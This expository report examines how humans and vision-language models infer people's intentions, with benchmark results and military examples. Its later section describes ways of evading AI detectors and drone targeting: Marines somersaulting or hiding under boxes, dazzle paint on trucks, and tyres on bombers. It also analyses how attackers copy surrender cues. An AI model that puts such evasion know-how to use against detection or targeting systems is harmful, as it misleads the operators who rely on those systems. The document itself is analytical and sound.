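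More ordinary footage was less revealing. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed four actors from across a table as they reached for a cup, either to drink from it or to move it. The videos showed the whole upper body, but hats hid the actors' eyes so that viewers could not follow their gaze. In the first experiment, the median score among 30 viewers was 50.8%. The researchers then registered their plan in advance and repeated the test online with 50 people, who averaged 46.9%. Their analysis found strong evidence that viewers did no better than chance. The researchers did not measure the actors' movements, so it is unclear whether the cues were missing or the viewers failed to use them.

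These experiments concern purposes that are about to change what the body does. A person about to pour must soon tilt the bottle over a glass, so it makes sense to grip it accordingly. A soldier who plans to surrender at a gate ten minutes away has no such mechanical reason to walk differently from a soldier on patrol. Tiredness, fear or a heavy load could alter his walk, but they could also alter the walk of a soldier on patrol.

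The viewers also knew there were only two possible answers, and the actors had no reason to hide which one was right. An ambusher does, and if he learns that his pursuers look for a hurried step, he can slow down. Cavallo and colleagues' 92.3% therefore can't be assumed to hold on a battlefield, even for a camera that could measure a soldier's joints as precisely as their equipment measured a hand.

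### Planning run backwards

People rarely have to judge a purpose from movement alone. They can use the surroundings, as with the can and the well, to work out which plan would make a movement sensible.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of reasoning into mathematics. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. *Inverse planning* starts with what someone did and works out which goals would have led a reasonably sensible person to do it. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

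P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before anyone sees the actions. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that goal would act this way. The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each result by the total for all goals so that the final probabilities, called *posteriors*, add up to 100%.

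To get the likelihoods, Baker and colleagues gave every step a penalty and assumed that people usually take the route to their goal with the smallest total penalty. They allowed for mistakes with the same softmax formula that classifiers use. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is higher for actions that lead to the goal with a smaller total penalty, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action.

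For example, suppose the soldier has only two routes to the well, and he walks past the one that would save him two units of effort. If he is going to the well, the probability that he ignores this shortcut is 1 / (1 + e^(2β)). With β at 2 this is about 2%, so ignoring the shortcut is strong evidence that he is going somewhere else. With β at 0.5 it is about 27%, and the evidence is much weaker, because a careless man might miss a shortcut anyway. An observer's conclusion about the soldier's goal therefore depends on how sensible the observer thinks he is.

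The researchers tested the theory with animated dots moving through simple mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot approach three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and rated how likely each one was. When the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, people at one point rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest steps suited both equally. A dot heading for B could have gone through the gap. When the wall had no gap, people gave A and B similar ratings for the same path. People interpreted the same movement differently depending on what else the dot could have done.

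A model that allowed goals to change along the way matched people's ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. A much simpler rule, that the dot was heading for whatever it had last moved towards, reached 0.96, so the full model often adds little. It does better when the latest steps are ambiguous but the earlier path is clear. Uber's software discarded this sort of evidence about earlier movement.

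In a third experiment, 23 people watched a dot travel to its goal from different starting points. After it had repeatedly detoured through the same place, they expected it to go there on later trips too. Baker and colleagues compare this to someone who walks home from the office, the doctor's or a meeting across town and always passes the same shop. One detour may be an accident, but several to the same place from different directions suggest that the person wants something there. A day of footage in which the soldier keeps returning to one bend in the road could reveal more about the soldier's purpose than a sharp video of a single walk.

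The correlations measure how well the models predicted people's judgements, not how often the models or the people were right about a real person. The viewers also had a lot of help, because they knew that the dots had goals and the first experiment showed them the three possible ones. Outside a maze, there is no fixed list of goals. Baker and colleagues note that "an infinite number of goals" could explain any behaviour, and that a complicated goal can always be made to fit better than a simple one. Their models therefore give complicated goals lower prior probabilities.

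Engineers have begun to build a similar procedure into vision-language models. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) train one module to propose goals that would explain a video and a second to choose among the best five, so the second module can't select the true goal if it isn't among those five. They state that they assume the observed person is not deceptive, which is reasonable for a household robot watching someone make coffee but not for an army watching its enemy.

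### A checkpoint in invented numbers

Bayes' rule also shows what happens when someone deceives. In an example with invented numbers, a person walks towards a military checkpoint. From past experience, the guards believe there is a 90% chance that he is a civilian, a 6% chance that he is a soldier who wants to surrender, and a 4% chance that he is an attacker.

First, a camera system classifies him as walking. People in all three groups walk to the checkpoint, so the likelihood of "walking" is the same for each. Multiplying all three priors by the same number and dividing by the total gives 90%, 6% and 4% again. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not change the guards' estimates.

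Then the person raises his hands. Suppose 1% of civilians, 80% of surrendering soldiers and 2% of attackers do this as they approach.

| | Prior | Likelihood of raised hands | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 16% |
| Surrendering soldier | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.0480 | 83% |
| Attacker | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 1% |

The products add up to 0.0578, and dividing each product by that total gives its posterior. A single gesture raises the probability of surrender from 6% to 83%.

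A better classifier would fix some errors. Suppose the software sometimes mistakes a civilian carrying a jar on her head for a person with raised hands, and so reports raised hands for 5% of civilians instead of 1%. The probability that a person reported with raised hands is surrendering then falls from 83% to 51%, because civilians are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces many false reports.

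It would not fix the next problem, which is that attackers notice that the guards relax when they see raised hands, and 80% of the attackers start to raise theirs.

| | Prior | Likelihood of raised hands | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 10% |
| Surrendering soldier | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.048 | 54% |
| Attacker | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.032 | 36% |

An attack is now nine times as likely after the person raises his hands as it was before, because the gesture still helps to distinguish surrendering soldiers and attackers from civilians but no longer helps to distinguish them from each other. Before the gesture, the ratio of surrendering soldiers to attackers was 6 to 4, or 1.5 to 1. When few attackers copied the gesture, raised hands multiplied this ratio by 0.80 / 0.02, or 40, to give 60 to 1. Once attackers copy the gesture as often as soldiers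 use it sincerely, the multiplier is 0.80 / 0.80, or 1, so the ratio stays at 1.5 to 1.

Soldiers who really want to surrender suffer most from the change. They raise their hands as before, but the guards now have good reason to fear them. This is partly why the law of war treats some feigned surrenders as a crime.

A system trained before the attackers changed their behaviour would have learned the old likelihood of 2%, and would go on reporting a 1% chance of attack when the true figure was 36%. This is a distribution shift that the enemy has caused deliberately. Collecting more of the old footage would only reinforce an outdated estimate.

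### Cheap and costly cues

An attacker copies a cue when he gains more than he gives up by doing so. A man with a bomb under his coat gives up almost nothing by raising his hands, but a rifleman has to let go of his rifle. How reliable a cue is therefore depends on what the particular deceiver would have to give up to copy it.

The guards could order something that a bomber can't do without revealing the bomb. Suppose they tell everyone with raised hands to stop at a distance, lift their shirts and turn around. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 90% of civilians and surrendering soldiers comply, but only 5% of attackers, because most attackers have a bomb under their clothes. Starting from the second table, a person who complies is about 15% likely to be a civilian, 82% likely to be a surrendering soldier and 3% likely to be an attacker. The order therefore restores most of the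 value that raised hands had lost as evidence.

This works because lifting a shirt is hard mainly for attackers. If it were equally hard for everyone, attackers and harmless people would be equally likely to comply, and the cue would not tell them apart. Some honest people will still fail to comply because they are wounded, deaf, ashamed or unable to understand the order. With the same numbers, about 16% of those who fail to comply are civilians or surrendering soldiers, so a rule of shooting everyone who keeps his shirt down would kill many harmless people.

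Attackers can also adapt again, for example by hiding the bomb in a bag. A cue is useful only while it is hard to copy. A soldier can put on a farmer's coat in a minute, but it is much harder for him to spend a season ploughing a field among neighbours who have known the farmer since childhood. Evidence that takes a long time to produce, or that depends on many independent witnesses, is usually harder to fake than evidence visible in a ten-second clip, but it is also harder to collect.

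The priors matter too, and a deceiver can try to influence them. If harmless people with empty bags walk past the checkpoint every day for a month, the guards may come to expect people with bags to be harmless. An attacker who comes on the last day benefits from that expectation, even though the guards' earlier observations were accurate.

### What behaviour cannot settle

The checkpoint calculation started with a list of three purposes and figures for how each group behaves. Two results from computer science concern what an observer can learn from behaviour alone, without such a list.

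In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to work out a person's *reward function* from their behaviour. A reward function gives each situation a number for how much the person wants to be in it. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest example gives every situation a reward of zero. Someone with this reward function has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it fits patrolling, fleeing and surrendering equally well.

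Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding rules for choosing among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. They preferred reward functions that made what the person did clearly better than the alternatives, and those with fewer or smaller rewards. These rules are reasonable, but they come from the researchers and not from the behaviour.

Their basic theory assumed that the observed person chooses well. Real people make mistakes, and an observer who tries to infer both what a person wants and how he goes wrong faces a deeper problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann set it out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treated behaviour as the product of two things, a reward and a way of turning rewards into actions. Very different pairs can produce the same behaviour, as in the case of a soldier who walks to the well every morning:

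| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the well | Picks the best action for his aims | Walks to the well |
| To stay away from the well | Picks the worst action for his aims | Walks to the well |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit whatever he wants | Walks to the well |

The second and third rows seem absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would express an explanation, and proved that absurd pairs like these are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. A realistic account of what people want and the mistakes they make is probably more complicated than these pairs. More observation does not help either, because the result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

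This last detail limits the theorem's relevance to the guards. If they knew what the man would do in every situation, they would know whether he was going to attack, and could decide how to respond without settling what he wanted. The three explanations in the table differ on what the soldier wants but give the same prediction of where he will walk tomorrow. The guards' difficulty is that they have seen a few seconds of behaviour and have to predict the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters more to someone trying to serve another person's preferences, because helping the soldier to get water and helping him to avoid the well are opposite tasks.

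People infer purposes despite both results by making assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply. They assume that other people get thirsty, dislike pain, and mostly do what they think will get them what they want. Some of these assumptions seem to appear in infancy. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of six to twelve months expected a person, or even a moving shape, to take an efficient route to its goal. An observer with these assumptions never seriously considers that the soldier hates the well and is bad at avoiding it. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out inferring purposes from behaviour alone, because nobody at a checkpoint has to rely on behaviour alone.

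A machine can use such assumptions too, whether programmers write them in, as Baker and colleagues did, or a vision-language model learns them from text. But they are least dependable when the observer and the observed have little in common. A guard may misread a gesture made by someone from the next province, where it means something else, and a model may make the same mistake if few people have written about that province.

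Shared assumptions also make deception easier. The man with the hidden bomb raises his hands because he knows what the guards will take the gesture to mean. He can predict their inference because he shares the assumptions that usually let them predict other people. The better he understands how they reason, the more precisely he can give them the evidence they are looking for.

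## How well current models explain why people act

Vision-language models learn from text many of the assumptions people use to infer purposes. To test how well the models explain actions, researchers show them a video, ask why someone in it did something, and compare the models' answers with people's. On one test, a small model trained for the task now scores higher than people. On a harder test from October 2026, the best model got about half the answers right, while people got more than nine in ten.

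### One action, several purposes

A person who points at a cup on a dinner table may want a drink, but if the cup is in a sink full of dirty ones, he may want someone to wash it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a test called *IntentQA* around cases like these, in which the same action serves different purposes. They first presented it in 2023 and published an extended version in September 2026.

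The test has 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of everyday social life. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. Most of the questions are about why someone did something or how they achieved a goal. The rest are about what someone did before or after another action, and their wording doesn't refer to purpose.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 78.5% |
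| The researchers' best system, which uses GPT-4 | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 without the video | 54.6% |
| InstructGPT, an older language model, without the video | 51.6% |
| The researchers' basic video model | 51.4% |

In the best system, a video model scores each of the five answers, and another model describes the video in words. GPT-4 then picks an answer using the question, the scores and the description. It did only 1.6 points worse without the scores, when it had just the question and the written description. The paper is recent, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results don't show how well current models do.

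The system answered 69.9% of "why" questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for people. The gap was wider on questions about what came before or after, where the system scored 50.7% and people scored 79.1%. The wording of these questions contains fewer clues about what the person in the video wanted, so a model has to get more from the footage.

### Answering without the video

InstructGPT answered more than half of the questions correctly from the text alone, about as many as a model that had the video. It could do this because people usually act for ordinary reasons and some of the five answer choices are more plausible than others. When asked why a child put a spoon in his mouth, InstructGPT correctly chose "eat food", while the models without a language model chose wrong answers that matched something visible in the video, such as scooping food.

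The same approach fails when the reason is unusual or easy to miss. Asked why a girl cried after taking off her first sock, InstructGPT guessed that she didn't want to give something to someone. In the video, she briefly hits her foot on the floor.

It is therefore misleading to compare the best system's 64.8% with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4 got 54.6% with no video, so the video added only about ten points. If a question mentions a soldier lowering a can into a well, a model can answer "to fetch water" without any footage, and it would give the same answer if the soldier had hidden explosives in the can.

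Li and colleagues also made *contrast sets*, in which they replaced one of the wrong answers with a slightly altered copy of the right one. When the right answer was "to push stroller", they added "to drive stroller". A model that only matches words to pictures may score both equally well, since both fit a video of a moving stroller. The table shows the results of changing the verb to a similar one.

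| Who answered | Original questions | Contrast set | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| Best system, with GPT-4 | 64.8% | 59.7% | 8.0% |
| Basic video model | 51.4% | 45.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 without the video | 54.6% | 54.0% | 1.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the video model relies on surface patterns, and the results support this. They also suggest, less convincingly, that language models without video hold up well because they use common sense, as people do. A model that never sees the video cannot be misled by an answer that fits the video, and it can reject "drive stroller" just because people rarely write it.

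An altered copy of the right answer can even help a model that is guessing. In one contrast set, the researchers changed the gender in the right answer, so that "put keyboard on her lap" might appear alongside "put keyboard on his lap". GPT-4's score without the video rose from 54.6% to 57.1%, probably because two nearly identical answers suggest that one of them is right. Some altered answers are also hard to call wrong. "Perch keyboard on his lap" counts as a mistake but describes much the same thing as "put keyboard on his lap".

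### A small model that outscores people

Models have caught up with people on IntentQA's multiple-choice questions. IntentVLM, a system by Rahimi and colleagues that proposes several goals and then chooses among them, answered 85.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for people. It scored 79.9% on a separate validation set. The part that chooses the answer has about 4 billion parameters, which is very small for a model in 2026.

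The model was trained on more than 12,000 of IntentQA's own training questions. It could have learned from them what people tend to want, but also what kind of answer the annotators preferred. It also scored 85.2% by choosing among five answers supplied for each question, rather than by proposing possible goals itself.

When Rahimi and colleagues removed the five answer options, performance fell sharply. They think the options narrow down the possibilities and let a model "exploit structural shortcuts". To grade the free-form answers, they counted how many words each shared with the reference answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, the full two-step system scored 19.2 on the test questions. A model trained to answer directly scored 13.2, but a model from the same family with no training on IntentQA scored 19.8.

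Counting shared words is a crude way to grade an explanation, since "to have a drink" and "because he is thirsty" have none in common. But the model without the special training also scored higher on a measure of similarity in meaning, by 41.0 to 34.7. IntentVLM is clearly good at recognising the best explanation on a list, but these results do not show that it is better at thinking of one, which is what someone watching the soldier on the road has to do.

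### Changing an explanation

An observer who thinks the soldier is going to the well should reconsider if the soldier walks past it. *Black Swan* (2024) tests whether models can explain surprising events and revise their explanations when new evidence contradicts them. It uses 1,655 short clips of accidents, pranks and other surprises, each cut into the parts before, during and after the surprise.

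Annotators watched each clip one part at a time. They wrote down what they thought would happen or had happened, then marked which of their explanations still held once they had seen more. The explanations they ruled out provided wrong answers that had seemed reasonable to someone with less evidence. The models then had to choose the right explanation from three, or classify a single explanation as still valid or not.

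| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an explanation, with the surprise hidden | 65.1% | 58.7% | 90.0% |
| Accept or reject an explanation, with the surprise hidden | 62.4% | 63.2% | 85.3% |
| Choose an explanation, with the whole clip | 79.3% | 71.0% | 95.3% |
| Accept or reject an explanation, with the whole clip | 60.1% | 52.9% | 92.0% |

The best model trailed people by up to 25 points on multiple choice and 32 points on yes/no questions. The 32-point gap is more striking because the models had the whole clip, including the surprise, and still often failed to tell whether an earlier explanation was valid. A yes/no score in the low sixties may not require much understanding, since VideoChat2, an open-source model, got 63.0% on the yes/no questions with the surprise hidden but did worse than guessing on the multiple-choice version.

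GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The clips are also short (median under nine seconds), and explaining an accident often means working out what happened rather than what anyone wanted. *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* (2025) extends the idea with statements that strengthen or weaken a conclusion about a video, and argues that most video tests never check whether new evidence changes the conclusion.

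### The frontier models of 2026

Scores for the leading models of 2026 on IntentQA and Black Swan are hard to find. The best evidence about these models comes from a newer test in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). It has 522 questions about images and silent videos that do not show the answers directly, so people have to infer them. One question is about why a person stops running after a bus. He might have given up, or the driver might have noticed him and stopped.

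The models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Another model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against the points it must contain, and the answer counts as correct only if it has all of them. Models from two other companies also graded a sample of the answers, and the three graders agreed with each other more than 95% of the time.

The *social* questions are about people's intentions and beliefs, their roles, and who has power over whom.

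| | All questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 40.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.0% | 21.0% |

When Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 53.6% to 6.6%. Most of the questions it still answered correctly had only two possible answers. Text alone is therefore much less useful here than in IntentQA, and the 53.6% is better evidence that a model is using the visual input.

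Social questions were the weakest category for 21 of the 25 models. On the social questions about intentions and beliefs, GPT-6 Astra got about 45% right, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35% and Claude Opus 5.5 27%.

The researchers also sorted the wrong answers by cause. On the questions about intentions and beliefs, 39% of the failures came from missing a decisive visual cue, 22% from confusing objects, people or roles, and 12% from misreading a movement or the order of events. The model misjudged the intention itself in only 23% of the failures. So the models may be able to explain why people carry cans to wells and still answer wrongly because they failed to detect the can.

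Looking more carefully does help, as it should if that is right. On a subset of 388 questions, the researchers gave models tools to inspect the pictures repeatedly, for instance by zooming in. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score rose from 41.2% to 57.7%, with a gain of 22 points on social questions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. It also gained about 18 points on video questions when it received up to 500 frames instead of 10.

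More reasoning helped less reliably. On questions about what had happened before the scene in the picture, GPT-6 Astra scored 14 points lower when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from "high" to the next setting. Models with tools sometimes analysed a picture for so long that they abandoned a correct first answer.

The scores are rising quickly. Three successive versions of Claude Opus got 14.2%, 22.4% and 34.8% on the social questions, so scores from October may soon be out of date.

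The question writers started with 3,466 questions and kept only those whose answers several independent reviewers all accepted, which removed the questions on which people disagree. People's score of 93.1% therefore does not mean that they read other people's purposes correctly 93% of the time. Guo and colleagues treat the results on intentions and beliefs as agreement with the annotators, "not as ground truth about the people depicted".

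### Will the pedestrian cross?

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators' opinions by waiting to see what a person does. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people in virtual reality who had to cross a space shared with automated shuttles. Given two seconds of video from the pedestrian's viewpoint, a model predicts whether the pedestrian will cross or yield during the next second.

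| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "yield" | 56.7% |
| Best vision-language model without training on the task | 63.2% |
| Specialised video model | 72.7% |
| Two vision-language models trained on the task | 77.7% and 78.9% |

One of the trained models improved to roughly 83% when it also received data on the pedestrian's movement and gaze. Extra information sometimes made models less accurate if they had not been trained on the task. For example, adding only the direction of the pedestrian's gaze reduced the best untrained model's accuracy from 63.2% to 59.0%. Telling that model to think step by step reduced it to 56.8%. In one case, a model reasoned that a shuttle was moving and had already passed, when it had stopped in front of the pedestrian.

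These vision-language models were all small, so the results do not show what a frontier model could do. They do show how much a model can improve when it is trained on examples from the setting where people will use it. A shuttle company can record thousands of crossings for this purpose, but an army can't easily collect thousands of labelled examples of ambushes.

The study also defines intention narrowly. "Cross" means that the pedestrian walked faster than a certain speed for most of the next second. Someone who wants to cross but stops to let a shuttle pass counts as yielding. Predicting movement in this way may be enough for a vehicle to avoid a collision like the one in Tempe, but it does not explain why the pedestrian is crossing.

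### Players who lie

Most people in these tests are not trying to mislead anyone. Exceptions include an IntentQA video in which someone points at something to distract children and win a game. *MISID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes deception its main subject, using about nine hours of video from strategy games in which players have secret roles, lie to one another and vote to eliminate players. Annotators marked 1,771 of the 3,962 speech segments as lies.

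The models had to work out each player's role and secret goal, and whether the player was lying. The game assigns the roles, so they are facts and don't depend on a viewer's impression.

The nine models that received video identified lies correctly 45.3% of the time on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. A language model graded explanations of players' hidden intentions on their facts and logic. The average score was 29.7 out of 100, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 49.5. The published results include no scores for people, so it is unclear how much of this is due to weak models and how much to good liars.

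Video did not seem to help. Models given only text, including written descriptions of the players' behaviour, averaged 34.2 on hidden intentions. The text and video groups contained different models, but Grok 4 Fast was tested both ways and scored 40.9 with text and 32.7 with video. Lin and colleagues report that when a player's words conflicted with the video, the models often invented visual details to match the words, so a lie could change even a model's description of the scene.

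The researchers got better results by splitting the work into steps. First, a model describes the pictures and sound without the transcript. The software then looks up relevant facts from earlier in the game, and finally a model draws conclusions from all the evidence. This raised the text models' average score on hidden intentions from 34.2 to 42.8. The method resembles the remedy suggested earlier for background bias, which is to name a movement from the person alone before considering the scene.

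The test covers only part of the problem, because its players deceive each other mainly by talking, while a soldier who strolls ahead of his pursuers can deceive them without speaking. The models were also older than those Guo and colleagues tested, and newer models may do better.

### What the tests leave out

A high score means different things on these tests, because they use different standards for a correct answer.

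| Test | Footage | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| IntentQA | Everyday social videos | Annotators' judgement |
| Black Swan | Short clips of surprising events | Judgement of annotators, who for some questions had seen only the beginning and end of the clip |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Images and silent videos | Judgement on which all reviewers agreed |
| Pedestrian study | Virtual reality | Walking speed during the next second |
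| MISID | Strategy games | Roles in the game, and annotators' labels |

A model with a perfect score on the first three tests would agree with attentive viewers. This is useful, but it does not protect against deception. A soldier who leads his pursuers into an ambush is performing for attentive viewers, and if they would all think he is on his way home, the model would give the same wrong answer.

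Even without deception, viewers' judgements of purpose can be debatable. In one IntentQA video, a guitarist walks over to a man playing a keytar, a keyboard worn like a guitar. The official answer is that the guitarist wants "to energise him". The researchers count GPT-4's answer, "make music", as a failure to grasp the deeper intention, though only the guitarist could confirm which answer is right.

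The clips are also too short to show much of what happened earlier. Two or nine seconds of video cannot show that the soldier has visited the same bend in the road every day this week. MISID is an exception, since its longest game has 555 turns. Lin and colleagues found that models had trouble connecting clues from different parts of a game.

None of the five tests was designed to test models on thermal images or distant footage, in which a person may be only a few pixels tall. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that models would do worse on these, because models that miss decisive cues in ordinary pictures will probably miss more in pictures with less detail. The section on the law of war describes some tests on drone images.

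Models also get no credit on these tests for saying that the footage does not show why someone is acting. Every IntentQA question has a right answer among its five options, and Guo and colleagues removed ambiguous questions. "I can't tell from this" would often be the best answer about the soldier on the road. The tests don't penalise a model for always offering a plausible purpose, but doing so at a checkpoint could get someone killed.

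### Better understanding or better stories

There is a good case that larger and better models are solving the problem of explaining why people act. A small model now scores higher than people on IntentQA's multiple-choice questions, which were hard for every system in 2023. Successive frontier models have made large gains on harder questions that they cannot answer from text alone. Many of their remaining errors come from overlooking something in the picture, and tools and extra frames already reduce such errors. On this view, models have most of the knowledge they need about people and will explain actions well once they can perceive scenes accurately.

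A sceptic could reply that the models have mainly become better at producing plausible explanations. The usual explanation for an action is usually correct, so a model can score well by giving it. This is how a language model with no video got half of IntentQA right. The models in MISID also invented visual evidence to support a story they had been given. If a model has learned which explanations people find plausible, it will give a convincing but false one when someone has arranged for the plausible explanation to be wrong.

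GPT-6 Astra performs far worse without images, which is strong evidence that frontier models use what is in the picture and don't just make up plausible stories. It would be unwise to assume that the remaining gap between them and people will last. But the tests that show this progress include few people with a reason to hide what they want. The results therefore support using these models to explain the behaviour of people who are not hiding anything, such as a customer in a shop or a patient in a hospital, but are much weaker evidence that the models can explain the behaviour of an enemy.

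A better test for the military case would use pairs of videos that end with the same clip of the soldier walking down the road. In each pair, one video would first show him filling his can every morning, and the other would first show him meeting armed men at the bend. A model that uses evidence of purpose should give different explanations for the two videos, and should not choose between them when given only the final clip. IntentQA comes close to this by pairing one action with several purposes, but its videos also differ in setting, so a model can often tell them apart from the scene alone.

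## Disguises, decoys and staged behaviour

Most people who try to deceive a vision system in the field have no access to the model or its confidence scores, so they have to guess what the model never saw in training, what it will mistake for the real thing, or what its operators will conclude from a correct label. Eight US Marines once guessed well enough to fool a detector every time they tried.

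### Eight Marines and a robot

Paul Scharre, an army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the Marines' story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA's Squad X programme was building technology to help infantry squads keep track of their surroundings, and part of it had to detect people approaching the squad in a city. Phil Root, a DARPA official, explained to Scharre that people are hard to detect because they look different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon, whereas a tank looks like a tank even when it moves.

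For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day they played a game against it. The Marines put the robot in the centre of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider, and anyone who could touch it before it detected him would win. Eight Marines tried, and the robot detected none of them. Their methods were simple:

- Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres.
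- Two hid under a cardboard box. Root said you could hear them giggling the whole time.
- One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

Root describes a game, not a controlled experiment, with no comparison group of Marines who walked up to the robot normally. A weak detector may therefore partly explain the eight successes.

Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023, because the field was advancing so quickly. By 2026, the leading vision-language models could recognise odd actions in still pictures about as well as people. One of them would probably notice a man behind a fir tree. But a small robot or a cheap drone may have to run a much smaller model, and the weakness the Marines exploited can affect any model that learns from examples.

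### Why walking Marines were not enough

Scharre attributes the robot's failure to distribution shift. It had learned from people walking, but on the seventh day the Marines somersaulted or hid behind cardboard and foliage.

Some invented numbers show why engineers can overlook such a weakness. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people who walk past it but only 5% of people who somersault. Its overall success rate depends on how common each movement is:

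detection rate = (share who walk × 95%) + (share who somersault × 5%)

If one person in a thousand somersaults, the detector finds 94.9% of people and looks excellent in a test on ordinary footage. If an enemy has everyone somersault, the same detector finds 5%. Rare movements stay rare in a shopping centre, but Scharre points out that armed forces work against opponents who will look for the rare cases and use them. He also warns against "mistaking performance for competence", which here would mean seeing the robot find walking Marines and concluding that it could find people in general.

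The detector gave no warning that it was failing to recognise what was in front of it. A detector typically reports an object only when the confidence score passes a threshold, so if a cardboard box with two Marines inside scores too low, the output is the same as for an empty street.

Distribution shift can also happen when nothing looks unusual. At the imaginary checkpoint described earlier, raised hands looked the same after attackers began to copy the gesture, but they no longer meant the same thing. Statisticians call this *concept shift*, a change in what the same inputs indicate, while a change in the inputs themselves is *covariate shift*. Training the robot on pictures of somersaulting Marines would probably have fixed its problem, but more pictures of raised hands would not fix the checkpoint's unless somebody also recorded which people turned out to be attackers.

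The robot failed to detect the Marines as people, so it never got as far as assessing their purpose. A human guard would easily have done both, because the behaviour that hid the Marines from the software was so strange that it would have made a person suspicious. The guard would have guessed that a cardboard box crossing a traffic circle probably had somebody under it, and that anyone somersaulting for 300 metres towards a military robot almost certainly wanted to get past it.

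### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white patterns began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, zebra-like stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

The trucks carry supplies behind the front, where Ukraine hunts them with drones such as the American-made Hornet. The Hornet's software can pick out possible targets, which an operator confirms or changes before the drone attacks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). Some experts have suggested it can also find and strike targets by itself, but a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology platform, said a human always authorises the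 strike.

The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised this kind of "dazzle" paint for ships in 1917. To aim a torpedo, a submarine crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading, and the clashing shapes made both harder to judge. The crew usually knew they were looking at a ship. Dazzle paint on a truck is supposed to stop software from recognising the truck at all.

Dazzle paint might deceive a classifier in the same way as a somersault, by making the target look unlike the classifier's training images. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution" in this way. His comments appear in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), published by his own laboratory, the Radionavigation Lab. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a similar weakness that a ship classifier could have. If all the warships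 in its training data were grey and the container ships were black, blue or green, it might learn to tell them apart by colour, and a navy could then repaint a destroyer so that the classifier labelled it a container ship.

So far, the public evidence that the stripes work is mostly photographs and expert opinion, not comparisons of strike rates for striped and plain trucks. The idea gets some support from an earlier Russian tactic of covering parked bombers with old tyres, which began in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse models, but it doesn't establish that the tyres saved any bombers.

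Simpler camouflage may have worked against some earlier systems. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) examined Russia's Lancet-3 drone, which reportedly had some ability to recognise targets. Combat footage showed it hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show it attacking camouflaged targets.

The stripes may not protect a truck for long. They may do nothing against a thermal camera, which detects heat from the engine. They also make the truck much easier for people to see, so Newdick thinks they are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera. An operator who supervises several drones may never look at a truck that the software has failed to flag, but one who does look will see it.

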